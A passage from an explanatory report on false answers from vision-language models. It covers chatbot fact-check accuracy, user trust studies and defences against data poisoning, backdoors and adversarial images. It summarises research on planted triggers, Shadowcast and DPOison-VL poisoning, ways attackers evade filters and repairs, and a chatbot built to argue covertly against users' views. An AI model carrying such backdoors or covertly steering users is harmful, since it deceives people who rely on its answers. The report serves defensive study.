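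Agreement is also a poor substitute for accuracy. Suppose, for simplicity, that every post is either true or false and that everyone's mistakes are independent. If a fact-checker is right with probability a and Grok with probability g, then

two fact-checkers agree with probability a² + (1 − a)²

Grok and a fact-checker agree with probability g·a + (1 − g)(1 − a)

Two people who are both wrong about the same post also agree, which is why each formula has a second term. Solving for a and g gives the last two columns of this table:

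| Version of the study | Grok agrees with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agree with each other | Implied accuracy of Grok | Implied accuracy of a fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, 100 posts | 54.5% | 64.0% | 59% | 76% |
| Later, 188 posts | 57.9% | 59.3% | 68% | 72% |

The implied accuracies should not be taken literally, because the real ratings included verdicts between true and false, and people who read the same misleading post tend to make the same mistakes. But they show that a modest gap in agreement can mean a gap in accuracy about twice as large.

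The fact-checkers' low agreement with one another suggests that many of the posts required judgment, such as deciding whether a true statistic gives a misleading impression. Questions about pictures more often have a definite answer. For example, a fact-checker who finds the original video can prove whether a crowd was on a beach in Goa.

An overall score can also hide a weakness with pictures because they are a small part of what people ask about. If 5 percent of questions concern pictures, as in Wack and Warren's sample, and Grok performs as it did in the Spanish study, its overall accuracy would be

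0.95 × 95.8% + 0.05 × 49.4% ≈ 93.5%

Grok would then look excellent while getting only half of the pictures right. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* reaches a similar view from experience. It accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against trusting it on a single picture from a conflict or fast-moving news story.

Asking a second chatbot helps only a little. In the earlier version of the study, Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. A user who sees such a disagreement knows that one chatbot is wrong, but not which. When both accept the same fake, as several models did with the aeroplane window, the second answer falsely reassures the user.

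### Telling a mistake from an attack

These errors have ordinary explanations, such as a search by description, a false caption, too few training pictures or a convincing fake, so they aren't evidence of poisoning. The testers don't report any sign that someone had tampered with a model.

The errors do show that a planted answer would appear within a minute under a post, or at the top of a search page, usually without a source. They also suggest that many deceivers don't need the techniques described earlier. The man who made the picture of the Philippine lawmaker generated a realistic image without computing an alteration to mislead an encoder, and Google's AI answered that it was real. Attackers still have reasons to compute such an alteration, since it can make a model name a particular person or product, and it may work on models that would recognise an ordinary fake.

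Ordinary errors also make real attacks harder to recognize. Suppose people ask a chatbot about 10,000 pictures, an attacker has doctored 10 of them, and the alteration works on 8. If the chatbot is also wrong about a tenth of the other 9,990 pictures, it gives 999 ordinary wrong answers and 8 planted ones. Any given wrong answer then has less than a 1 percent chance of coming from an attack. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many doctored pictures are in circulation, but as long as attacks are much rarer than mistakes, it will be reasonable to guess that a wrong answer is an ordinary mistake, even when an attack caused it.

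Repeating the question does not reliably separate poisoning from ordinary error. A poisoned model should make the same mistake about its target consistently, while many ordinary errors change when the user searches again or submits a screenshot instead of the original. But some ordinary errors are just as stable. Most of the chatbots mistook Pope Leo for an earlier pope, and Xu and colleagues deliberately produced the same pattern when they made a model call Trump "Biden". This kind of error can result from too few pictures of a pope or from a few dozen poisoned pictures of a politician.

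Comparing models doesn't settle the question either. If only one model gives the false answer, its training data may be at fault, or it may just be a weaker model. If several models give it, the picture may contain an alteration that carries over from one model to another, or it may be an ordinary fake that misleads them all. And no one can take a new photograph of last month's news event to check whether the first was doctored.

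To go further, an investigator would need the exact image file, the model version, a record of the pages it retrieved and, for suspected poisoning, access to the training data. The company that runs the model may have all of these, but the person who asked the question usually has only a screenshot of the answer.

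## Do people believe fluent but false answers about images?

A planted answer does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. Suppose an app wrongly tells a driver that a dashboard light means low fuel. Trust is the driver's expectation that the app is right about dashboard lights. Reliance is filling the tank because of the answer, and belief change is coming to think that the light means low fuel. Each can occur without the others. A driver who distrusts the app may fill the tank anyway because it costs little, and one who believes the answer may still see a mechanic because an engine fault would be expensive. A survey of how much people trust AI therefore can't show how often they act on its mistakes.

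Users can sometimes check an answer against the picture, as when a red car is described as blue. But they may not know how to interpret what they see, as with an unfamiliar mushroom, a scan or a warning light. The picture may also lack the evidence they need. A photograph of a crowd on a beach, for example, may not reveal the country or the year. Checking works best for questions people can answer by looking, which they have little reason to ask. It often fails for questions about identity, place, date, diagnosis and safety.

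### Judging answers without the picture

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge answers they can't check. Participants recruited online read a question, a VLM's answer and its explanation without seeing the picture, then judged whether the answer was correct or chose "unsure". The researchers used 100 questions from VizWiz, the collection of blind people's questions, and 100 from A-OKVQA, whose questions require general knowledge. For each collection and each version of the display, 30 people made 300 judgments.

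One question was what time of day a photograph showed. The VLM answered "noon" and cited a clock on a building and shadows that suggested a high sun. The right answer was "afternoon". The explanation sounds careful, but it doesn't give the time on the clock, and a reader who can't see the photograph can't tell that the description of the shadows is wrong.

Some participants also saw a score for the explanation, which combined two measures. For visual fidelity, another model turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and counted the share it could confirm, here 0.50. Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the given answer compared with the alternatives. This explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, and gave almost no support to "dawn":

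contrastiveness = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57

combined score = 0.50 × 0.57 ≈ 0.29

On A-OKVQA, showing people the combined score with an explanation, rather than the explanation alone, made their judgments 11.1 percentage points more accurate and cut their rate of believing wrong answers by 15.4 points. Random scores helped less, so people were using the information in the score, not just reacting to its presence.

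The average score gap between right and wrong answers was 0.30 on A-OKVQA but only 0.06 on VizWiz, partly because the VizWiz answer key rejects some valid answers. People's judgments on VizWiz still improved. But the participants were sighted people who briefly couldn't see a picture, and they knew their task was to find mistakes. Ordinary users usually don't have a score or a reason to look for errors.

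### When people can see the picture

People who can see the picture may still fail to recognise a model's weakness. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave VLMs pictures with the colour removed but showed participants the same pictures in full colour. As with an adversarial image, the participants didn't know that the model had received a different version of the picture.

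The experiment had 160 participants with normal colour vision. Half saw only the model's answers, and half also saw its explanations. For each of 32 answers, participants rated the system on qualities that included colour recognition and overall competence. The researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly when the image was in colour and incorrectly when it was in grey. For one outdoor scene, a model that received the grey version answered that the season was "fall" and explained that "the trees are green and the grass is dry", although its input contained no green.

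Explanations generally made the system seem more competent, whether or not it was performing well, although Sieker and colleagues had expected them to expose the problem. The models were small and now outdated, and they gave one-line reasons. A current model's longer explanation might be more convincing, but it would also give viewers more details to check against the picture.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

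In a larger, text-only experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question, sometimes incorrectly, and provided an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

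| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly without help, so many participants would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

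Explanations also reduced how often participants said they would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from 65.3 percent of the time to 27.6 percent. This could matter for doctored images, because a follow-up question can reveal details that don't match what the user sees.

The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. Retrieval poisoning would remove the advantage of good sources, since the link would lead to the false material.

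Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the model answered "yes" but gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million, about half. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. An adversarial image may not cause such contradictions, because the model can reason consistently about the wrong object.

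### Length, detail and tone

An answer with an explanation is also longer, so Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much length matters by itself. Another text-only study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. AI systems and skilled people argued for policies in written conversations. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent each reply almost immediately. When the researchers limited it to about the length and speed of a human debater, with replies of roughly 55 words sent after a minute and a half, its effect on people's opinions fell by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, and it did no better than the debaters.

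The shorter replies also contained fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Readers' sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

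A confident tone didn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer expressions of doubt, and its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The researchers changed length and speed together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Most of the claims in a long, poisoned description of a picture may be true. The model that called Trump "Biden" described the suit and tie correctly. Those correct details might make the false name more believable to someone who checks a few of them, but neither text-only study tested answers about pictures.

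### Blind and low-vision users

Blind people can never see the picture they are asking about. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks. They used a GPT-4o-based app 551 times to read mail, find seats, check food and identify medicines, and asked 626 follow-up questions.

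The app's first description of a photograph contained no false details in 91.8 percent of cases. It did worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2 percent incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8 percent. Questions about text and graphics had the highest error rate, 34.6 percent, and mistakes such as giving a dose as 200 milligrams instead of 100 were hard to notice.

Participants nevertheless gave the app an average trustworthiness rating of 3.76 out of 5. Only 26 of 446 completed entries, or about 6 percent, had one of the two lowest ratings. Many of the other entries contained only an accurate description, so trusting those may have been reasonable. But the low ratings typically came when a user could check the answer immediately. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, and the app reported none, but a friend nearby could see it. Without the friend, the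 participant might have given the answer an ordinary rating.

Users check answers more carefully when the stakes are higher. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) said they would double-check anything to do with medicine. When less was at stake, people often blamed themselves for a mistake, assuming that they had pointed the camera badly or that the light was poor. Users could also blame the photograph for a planted error, and they would then have no reason to suspect the model. *Say It My Way* (2026) found that blind users checked text less often than descriptions or the positions of objects. That is unfortunate because the app in the diary study often misread text.

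In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) measured how many errors blind and low-vision people catch when they are looking for them. Fifteen regular users of image description tools each had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable in descriptions of nine difficult pictures. For three pictures they received one description, for three a list of nine descriptions from three models, and for three a merged version that showed where the nine agreed and disagreed.

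| What participants received | False claims caught | Claims flagged without good reason | Rated reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 7 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 42 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Merged version | 63 | 13 | 3.93 |

Fifteen people who each studied three pictures, with one description per picture, caught only seven false claims in total. Comparing nine descriptions helped a great deal, though less than the table suggests, because nine descriptions contain more false claims to find than one. Participants also flagged more claims without good reason when comparing.

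When they had only one description, they flagged 24 claims, 13 of them for lack of detail and five for uncertain wording. Neither clue would have helped them spot a detailed, confident falsehood. When they could compare descriptions, nearly all their suspicions came from disagreements, which would not reveal an error that the descriptions shared.

Touch may also help blind people question false AI answers about images. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), blind participants in an earlier study became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image by touch, layer by layer, than when they read a caption.

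### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Expertise doesn't fully protect people either. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose patients from written lists of symptoms, with 20 doctors in each version of the experiment. For each of 30 cases, a doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's suggestion and stated confidence, and made a final choice. The doctor then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right about 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the doctors without it.

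The researchers looked at cases where a doctor's first choice differed from the AI's. When trust was high, doctors switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when trust was lower. But doctors with low trust rejected correct AI diagnoses 68 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Making doctors more suspicious of all AI suggestions would therefore replace some errors with others. It worked better to show reasons against the AI's suggestion when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low.

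This experiment used no scans, and doctors who can look at a scan themselves might overrule a wrong AI reading more often. But the doctors in the study learned the right answer within moments of each decision, so they could adjust how much they trusted the AI, while a hospital may not know for weeks whether a reading was wrong. The planted instructions that made models overlook visible cancers would do the most harm where doctors had come to trust a tool that was usually right.

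### Can slanted descriptions change opinions?

An attacker can also plant a biased opinion, such as praise for a hamburger. Two text-only studies from 2026 suggest how much this might influence people.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Other users had the ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which it argued openly against their view.

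| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical number of words about the topic in one conversation | 54 | 212 |

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Relative to that variation, the covert effect was small, but it was statistically significant. The 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance.

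One reason for the weak effect is that the argument often didn't reach people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the effect by 0.51, the increase in the share of people who met the chatbot's argument:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

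Even among people who encountered the argument, the effect was therefore about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

A slanted answer about an image falls somewhere between these cases. The user raises the subject by asking about the picture, so someone who photographs a hamburger and asks whether it is healthy will get the planted judgment as the main answer. But that answer may be only a few sentences long, and most people won't ask about the chosen subject often. Neither figure in the study measures this situation directly.

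Users of the covert chatbot also rated it slightly more biased, by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company risks losing customers this way. An outsider who poisons someone else's model doesn't face that risk.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well an AI persuades people who engage with it at length, using four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On policy questions, champion debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

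The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, much longer than it takes to read a photo's description. When the researchers resurveyed many of the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One slanted description is therefore unlikely to change a settled opinion for long. A model that argues throughout a long conversation about a picture could have more influence.

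### Why a mushroom differs from an opinion

These persuasion results are a poor guide to the danger of a false identification. Most people already have some view about a policy, and an argument has to change it. A person who asks whether a wild mushroom is edible may have no view, so the answer doesn't have to overcome an existing belief. Kim and colleagues' factual questions are closer to this situation, and participants agreed with wrong answers most of the time.

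The consequences also differ. An average shift of 13 points can mean that many people moved slightly, and it usually takes many people to change an election. A forager either eats the mushroom or doesn't, so believing one false answer is enough to poison someone, even if the belief would have faded after six months.

On the other hand, someone else can supply the right answer to a factual question. The forager can ask an expert, and the danger gives them a reason to do so, as it did for the blind user who double-checked medicines. Whether people check may depend more on how dangerous the question seems to them than on how persuasive the AI is. A driver who reads the false answer "low fuel" has no such warning, because it describes a minor problem.

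### What nobody has measured here

None of the experiments described here measured whether people believed a poisoned VLM's answers. Xu and colleagues came closest with their survey, but they didn't ask about belief. In *Trust in Vision-Language Models*, Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) observe that studies of trust in VLMs rarely involve users directly. They ran a pilot workshop with eight people.

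Studies of ordinary mistakes are relevant because a planted answer can be word for word the same as a mistaken one. But an attacker can avoid the absurd errors that people notice at once and choose a falsehood that is plausible, consistent and difficult to check. People may therefore catch planted errors less often than ordinary ones.

Researchers could test this directly by showing people an unaltered photograph and an answer from either a clean or a poisoned model, without revealing which. They would ask people what they believed before and after reading the answer, and have them make a choice that depended on the answer, such as whether to refuel or call a mechanic. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the poison from the mistakes people would have made anyway.

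## What can detect or prevent planted false answers?

Developers can check data before training, repair the model afterwards, or screen the pictures it receives. Companies that run chatbots can also control which sources the model searches and how it presents its answers. Most of these defences work against one kind of attack and do little about the others.

### Checking where data and models came from

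After the warning from Carlini and colleagues, some dataset maintainers adopted cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a developer notice if someone has replaced a picture at an expired web address. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* that developers can similarly check a model's encoder and language model by comparing them with the publicly released versions.

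Checking a model file costs almost nothing, whereas a strict check of web pictures also discards the many that have changed for harmless reasons.

A hash also can't reveal poisoned data that was in the file when the publisher released it. Records of who contributed each example, and when, help more in that case. A developer who finds one planted example can remove everything else from the same contributor and retrain the model. But somebody has to keep these records, an attacker can contribute under several names, and the records don't show which example to suspect first.

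### Why a matching caption proves little

Many developers filter training data by comparing each picture's embedding with its caption's embedding and discarding the least similar pairs. This works well against crude poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on 19 attack set-ups, and the filter removed at least 97 percent of the poison from two early attacks by Carlini and Terzis.

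The same filter removed none of the Shadowcast poison, although it discarded 5 percent of the clean pairs. The caption of a doctored picture of a fuel light describes a fuel light, so the pair looks normal. Another filter, which uses a VLM to look for contradictions between picture and text, caught 14 percent of the poison and discarded 23 percent of the clean data. The encoder the attacker used to make the picture might reveal the mismatch, since it places the picture among engine lights, but a developer wouldn't know which encoder that was.

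Li and colleagues designed a filter that compares each pair with the rest of the dataset. For each example, it finds the ten pictures with the most similar embeddings and then checks whether their texts are similar too:

gap = average similarity of the pictures − average similarity of their texts

To use invented numbers, suppose an ordinary picture of a fuel light has a similarity of 0.90 to ten other pictures, and its caption has a similarity of 0.80 to theirs, so the gap is 0.10. A doctored picture of a fuel light may be just as similar to its ten neighbours, but if most of those show engine lights, the caption similarity will be lower (0.35) and the gap will rise to 0.55. The filter also finds examples with similar texts and compares their pictures, and it looks for unusual phrases that recur across examples.

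The method combines the measurements into five rankings and searches for examples near the top of several. It then determines how much data to remove without requiring the amount of poisoned data as an input.

This approach caught all of the Shadowcast poison but also discarded 7.4 percent of the clean data. Across the 19 set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean examples. In 13 of the 19, the attack succeeded at most 1 percent of the time against models trained on the filtered data.

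The filter seems to detect something the attack depends on. When the researchers weakened Shadowcast so that it succeeded 10 or 55 percent of the time instead of 97 percent, the poisoned examples became harder to tell from clean ones. An attacker who makes the poison look more normal to avoid detection may therefore also make it less effective.

Removing most of the poison isn't always enough to stop an attack. In one attack on a model that matches pictures with text, a filter caught 91 percent of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94 percent of the time. When the researchers removed all the poison in a separate test, the success rate fell to 1.55 percent.

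The filter was also less reliable when poison was scarce. For one backdoor, it missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5 percent. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could evade it in some cases. When the researchers varied the wording of the poisoned texts for another backdoor, the share of poison the filter caught fell to 12.67 percent, and the attack succeeded 16.49 percent of the time.

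The filter's drawbacks are greatest for developers whose data is clean. With no poison present, it still removed 5 to 10 percent of the examples in single-source datasets and 20 percent of those in a mixed one. At those rates, a set the size of Qwen3-VL's 1.2 million instruction examples would lose between 60,000 and 240,000 good examples. Li and colleagues also warn that the filter may remove more from some sources than from others, which would change what the model learns about.

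### Preference data is harder to filter

*DPOison-VL*, the paper whose attack hides false preferences in doctored pictures, also tested several defences. The researchers mixed poisoned pictures of cars and traffic lights with clean ones and applied three methods that look for unusual embeddings. When the best method discarded a tenth of the pictures, it caught 12.9 percent of the poisoned ones, compared with the 10 percent that discarding at random would have caught. The other two methods caught less than 1 percent, which suggests that the poisoned pictures looked more typical than the clean ones.

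These methods assess each picture by its distance from other pictures, while the attack depends on how a picture and a pair of answers change the model during training. The filter by Li and colleagues looks for patterns across many examples, so it might work better, but they didn't test it on preference data.

Developers can also alter the pictures. Resizing and cropping take little compute, and in *DPOison-VL* they left the model's correct answers about other pictures intact. But they mostly just increased the amount of poisoned data the attacker needed. Even with resizing or cropping, the model called Trump "Biden" about 90 percent of the time when 3 percent of the preference pairs were poisoned. It called red lights green at a similar rate when 4 percent were poisoned.

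JPEG compression clearly stopped only one of the three attacks, the one that made the model call red cars blue. The Trump attack remained strong, and the traffic-light attack needed more poisoned examples to work. Shadowcast also worked despite compression when its makers designed it to withstand compression, so a developer shouldn't rely on compression alone.

### Removing hijacked directions

If poisoned data gets into training, the developer may be able to repair the trained model. Yang and colleagues' method removes a backdoor by comparing the changes in the suspect model's parameters to those that clean training would have produced.

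Let W₀ be a table of the model's parameters before fine-tuning and W the same table afterwards. The change is

ΔW = W − W₀

Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, breaks this change into directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. The defender then briefly trains the original model on a few clean examples and finds the main directions of the change this training causes. Eight training steps on 64 examples in total were enough, because the main directions hardly moved after the second step.

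Most directions in the two changes nearly coincide, with angles below 30 degrees. In a backdoored model, however, at least one direction lies more than 70 degrees from anything in the clean change. Yang and colleagues call these directions "hijacked" because they serve the backdoor instead of the task. The method treats any direction above 50 degrees as hijacked and subtracts it:

W′ = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

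D holds the hijacked directions, and multiplying by D Dᵀ gives the part of the change that lies along them. Suppose fine-tuning changed two parameters by (0.7, 0.3), and clean training would change only the first. The hijacked direction is then (0, 1), so the method removes the 0.3 and leaves (0.7, 0).

The researchers tested six backdoors on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In all of them, a trigger in the picture made the model write "you have been hacked lol". These are the results for questions about pictures, with accuracy measured on ordinary questions:

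| Backdoor and trigger | LLaVA-1.5: attack success before | LLaVA-1.5: accuracy before → after | Qwen3-VL: attack success before | Qwen3-VL: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, a patch of noise | 92.3% | 76.9 → 77.5% | 100.0% | 84.2 → 80.0% |
| Blended, a faint cartoon over the picture | 98.8% | 67.8 → 65.5% | 97.5% | 83.6 → 86.0% |
| WaNet, a slight warping | 95.7% | 76.1 → 79.7% | 96.8% | 84.9 → 84.6% |
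| ISSBA, an invisible pattern unique to each picture | 99.2% | 66.4 → 66.8% | 99.8% | 83.1 → 84.8% |
| TrojVLM, a patch | 99.8% | 75.4 → 76.7% | 100.0% | 83.7 → 81.3% |
| VLOOD, a patch | 99.4% | 70.2 → 61.4% | 100.0% | 85.3 → 84.6% |

After the repair, the success rate of every attack fell to 0 percent, including when the models wrote captions, where the rates had been between 82 and 100 percent. Accuracy usually changed little, though one LLaVA-1.5 model lost nearly nine points.

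Older repairs were much less reliable. For example, training the backdoored Qwen3-VL on 1,000 clean examples almost removed the Blended backdoor but reduced the model's accuracy from 83.6 to 8.7 percent. The choice of directions also mattered, because after the same number of random directions were removed from LLaVA-1.5, the backdoors still succeeded 37 to 71 percent of the time on average.

The repair takes less than a minute on one graphics card and adds no delay when people use the model. When applied to an unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 model, however, it lowered question-answering accuracy from 71.0 to 66.9 percent, although it slightly improved scores on three similar tests.

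The method also worked on Liu and Zhang's compromised encoder. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 96.9 to 6.8 percent, not far above the 2.7 percent measured on clean pictures.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the directions of clean training. With the usual limit of 50 degrees, these backdoors still succeeded more than 91 percent of the time. Lowering the limit to 20 degrees reduced their success rate to zero with little loss of caption quality. Training backdoors to stay even closer to the clean directions was enough to make them fail. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested only one kind of backdoor against the stricter limit, and a defender has to choose the limit without knowing what the attacker did.

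Yang and colleagues didn't test their method on poisoning that works without a trigger, such as Shadowcast. A false association between engine lights and the words "low fuel" might also create an unusual direction, or it might look like ordinary learning, because each poisoned example resembles a normal one. The method also needs a trustworthy earlier version of the model, so it can't help if the model was already poisoned when the developer downloaded it.

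### Looking for triggers while the model answers

Other defences leave the model unchanged and examine each picture when it arrives. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* describes one called CleanSight. As a VLM writes, it gives some parts of its input more weight than others, which is called attention. The researchers found that the parts of a picture containing a trigger draw attention away from the text of the question. CleanSight looks for this imbalance and removes the suspicious image tokens.

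Yang and colleagues compared CleanSight with PurMM, another defence based on attention. Both completely stopped BadNet on LLaVA-1.5. But TrojVLM, which inserts its phrase into an otherwise normal caption, succeeded 11.7 percent of the time against CleanSight and 50 percent against PurMM. The average response time rose from about 1.5 seconds to 2.2 with CleanSight and 4.7 with PurMM.

Another approach is to change the picture slightly several times and compare the answers. According to *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an older defence called STRIP does this and raises an alarm if the output stays suspiciously certain, because a trigger tends to force the same result whatever else the picture shows. The paper notes that STRIP was designed for models with a single kind of input, and that several other well-known defences work only on classifiers.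 Certainty is harder to measure in a VLM because it can express one answer in many ways.

Lin and colleagues, whose backdoor lets the attacker choose the false description later, suggest processing the same picture with several encoders and checking whether the results agree. They also suggest searching the picture for abnormal regions, but they tested neither idea. Running several encoders would require more computation for every answer. None of these methods has an obvious trigger to find when a poisoned model misreads an untouched photograph.

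### Why doctored images remain a problem

Neither clean training data nor a repaired model protects people from an adversarial image. Zhang and colleagues, who misled six commercial models with doctored pictures, argue that the problem of making perception itself robust is still unsolved and likely to remain so in the near future.

They argue mainly from the record of earlier defences. In 2017, researchers evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial images. A later study examined nine defences from a major 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making the attacker's calculations difficult, an obstacle that other calculations could get around. Another study tested thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them. In all three studies, the researchers adapted their attacks to the defences, as a real attacker would.

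Two approaches have withstood such tests better, but both have serious drawbacks. Adversarial training trains the model on doctored pictures paired with the correct answers. It becomes impractical as models grow, protects mainly against the kinds of alteration used in training, and makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Certified defences prove mathematically that no alteration below a certain size can change the result. That size is usually smaller than the alterations that people fail to notice, and the calculations take a lot of computing power.

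Even a good defence may not be enough, because the attacker can try again. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that resists 95 percent of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts worked would be

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of working and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51 percent after 14 attempts and 90 percent after 45. The attacker then publishes only the picture that worked. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can also change the picture, the target or the question. A company could make this harder by limiting how often an account can submit similar pictures, at the risk of blocking honest users.

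Zhang and colleagues think companies can make the whole system safer even if the model's perception remains easy to mislead. The system might detect contradictions, show users where an answer came from, or limit how far a false answer spreads.

### Second opinions, visible text and longer answers

Comparing answers from several models helps most when only one model is poisoned, since the others probably learned from different data. It helps less against a doctored picture, because most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested made the same mistake about the acne drug. Each extra model also adds cost and delay.

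Comparing the model's answers to altered copies of the picture might reveal an adversarial image that stops working when it is altered. But the pictures made by Zhang and colleagues could still mislead a reverse image search after someone took a screenshot of them. A poisoned model may also give the same false answer for every copy of the driver's photograph.

A less demanding check is to read the words in the picture. A system could transcribe the name on a medicine box and compare it with the product the model identifies. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack failed when questions were about the text of a news screenshot. But labels can be false, and the experiments with medical images showed how easily planted text can mislead a model. The system should therefore treat text as evidence to compare with the rest of the picture, not as an instruction or proof. Pictures of mushrooms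 and dashboard symbols often have no text to check.

A longer answer can also expose a doctored picture, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend that models state their reasoning. A company could require models to at least name the object in any answer about safety, even when the user wants a single word. The extra words take little time to read.

This works only if the user can compare the explanation with the object. A driver who doesn't know the engine symbol is unlikely to spot the error when a fluent explanation calls it a fuel symbol. The studies of trust found that explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong answers.

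### Photographs with a signature

A camera can cryptographically sign a photograph when taking it, so that anyone with the right software can later check whether the file has changed. A doctored copy of a signed photograph, whether of the moon landing or a product, would fail this check whatever the alteration was meant to do. Because the software doesn't need to recognise an attack, it doesn't have to keep up with new methods of attack.

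Zhang and colleagues call this a hypothetical solution. It would require cameras, websites and chatbots to support the same system. Cropping or compressing a picture also changes the file, so a simple signature check would reject many legitimate copies. The researchers cite work on cryptographic proofs that allow certain edits while preserving the link to the original.

A signature can't show that the scene is genuine, since somebody can photograph a staged event or a picture on a screen. Older photographs have no signature, so a system that treated every unsigned picture as suspicious would reject most of the historical record. Signatures also don't protect against a poisoned model, which still gives a wrong answer about the driver's authentic photograph.

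### Controlling what the model looks up

A company can limit a search to sources it has checked. An app for drivers, for example, could use only the manufacturer's manuals, which would keep out a stranger's page about engine lights. But the app couldn't answer questions the manuals don't cover. The limit protects against poisoning only as long as nobody tampers with the approved sources.

On the open web, a system has to compare sources instead. Fetching more records helps if they come from independent sources, but less if the attacker has planted several. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with edited pictures, fetching three records instead of one helped only a little. A system could require two unrelated publishers to agree before it gave advice about a medicine. It would then refuse more questions about obscure products, for which a second reliable source may not exist.

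Writing new captions for retrieved images removes text planted in the old captions, but it doesn't remove false details in the images themselves. The captioning model also requires extra computation and introduces its own mistakes.

If these checks fail, the company can find and delete the planted record, but it also has to clear stored copies and summaries made from it. A log linking each answer to the records behind it would help an investigator find the source and the other people who received the same false information. The log takes up storage and may contain users' private pictures and questions, so the company has to protect it and decide how long to keep it.

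### What to show the person who asks

Links to sources let users check an answer, although few people follow them. The system could also point to the part of the picture it used, so that a user could see whether the "fuel pump" was there. That wouldn't help someone who can't see the picture or recognise the symbol.

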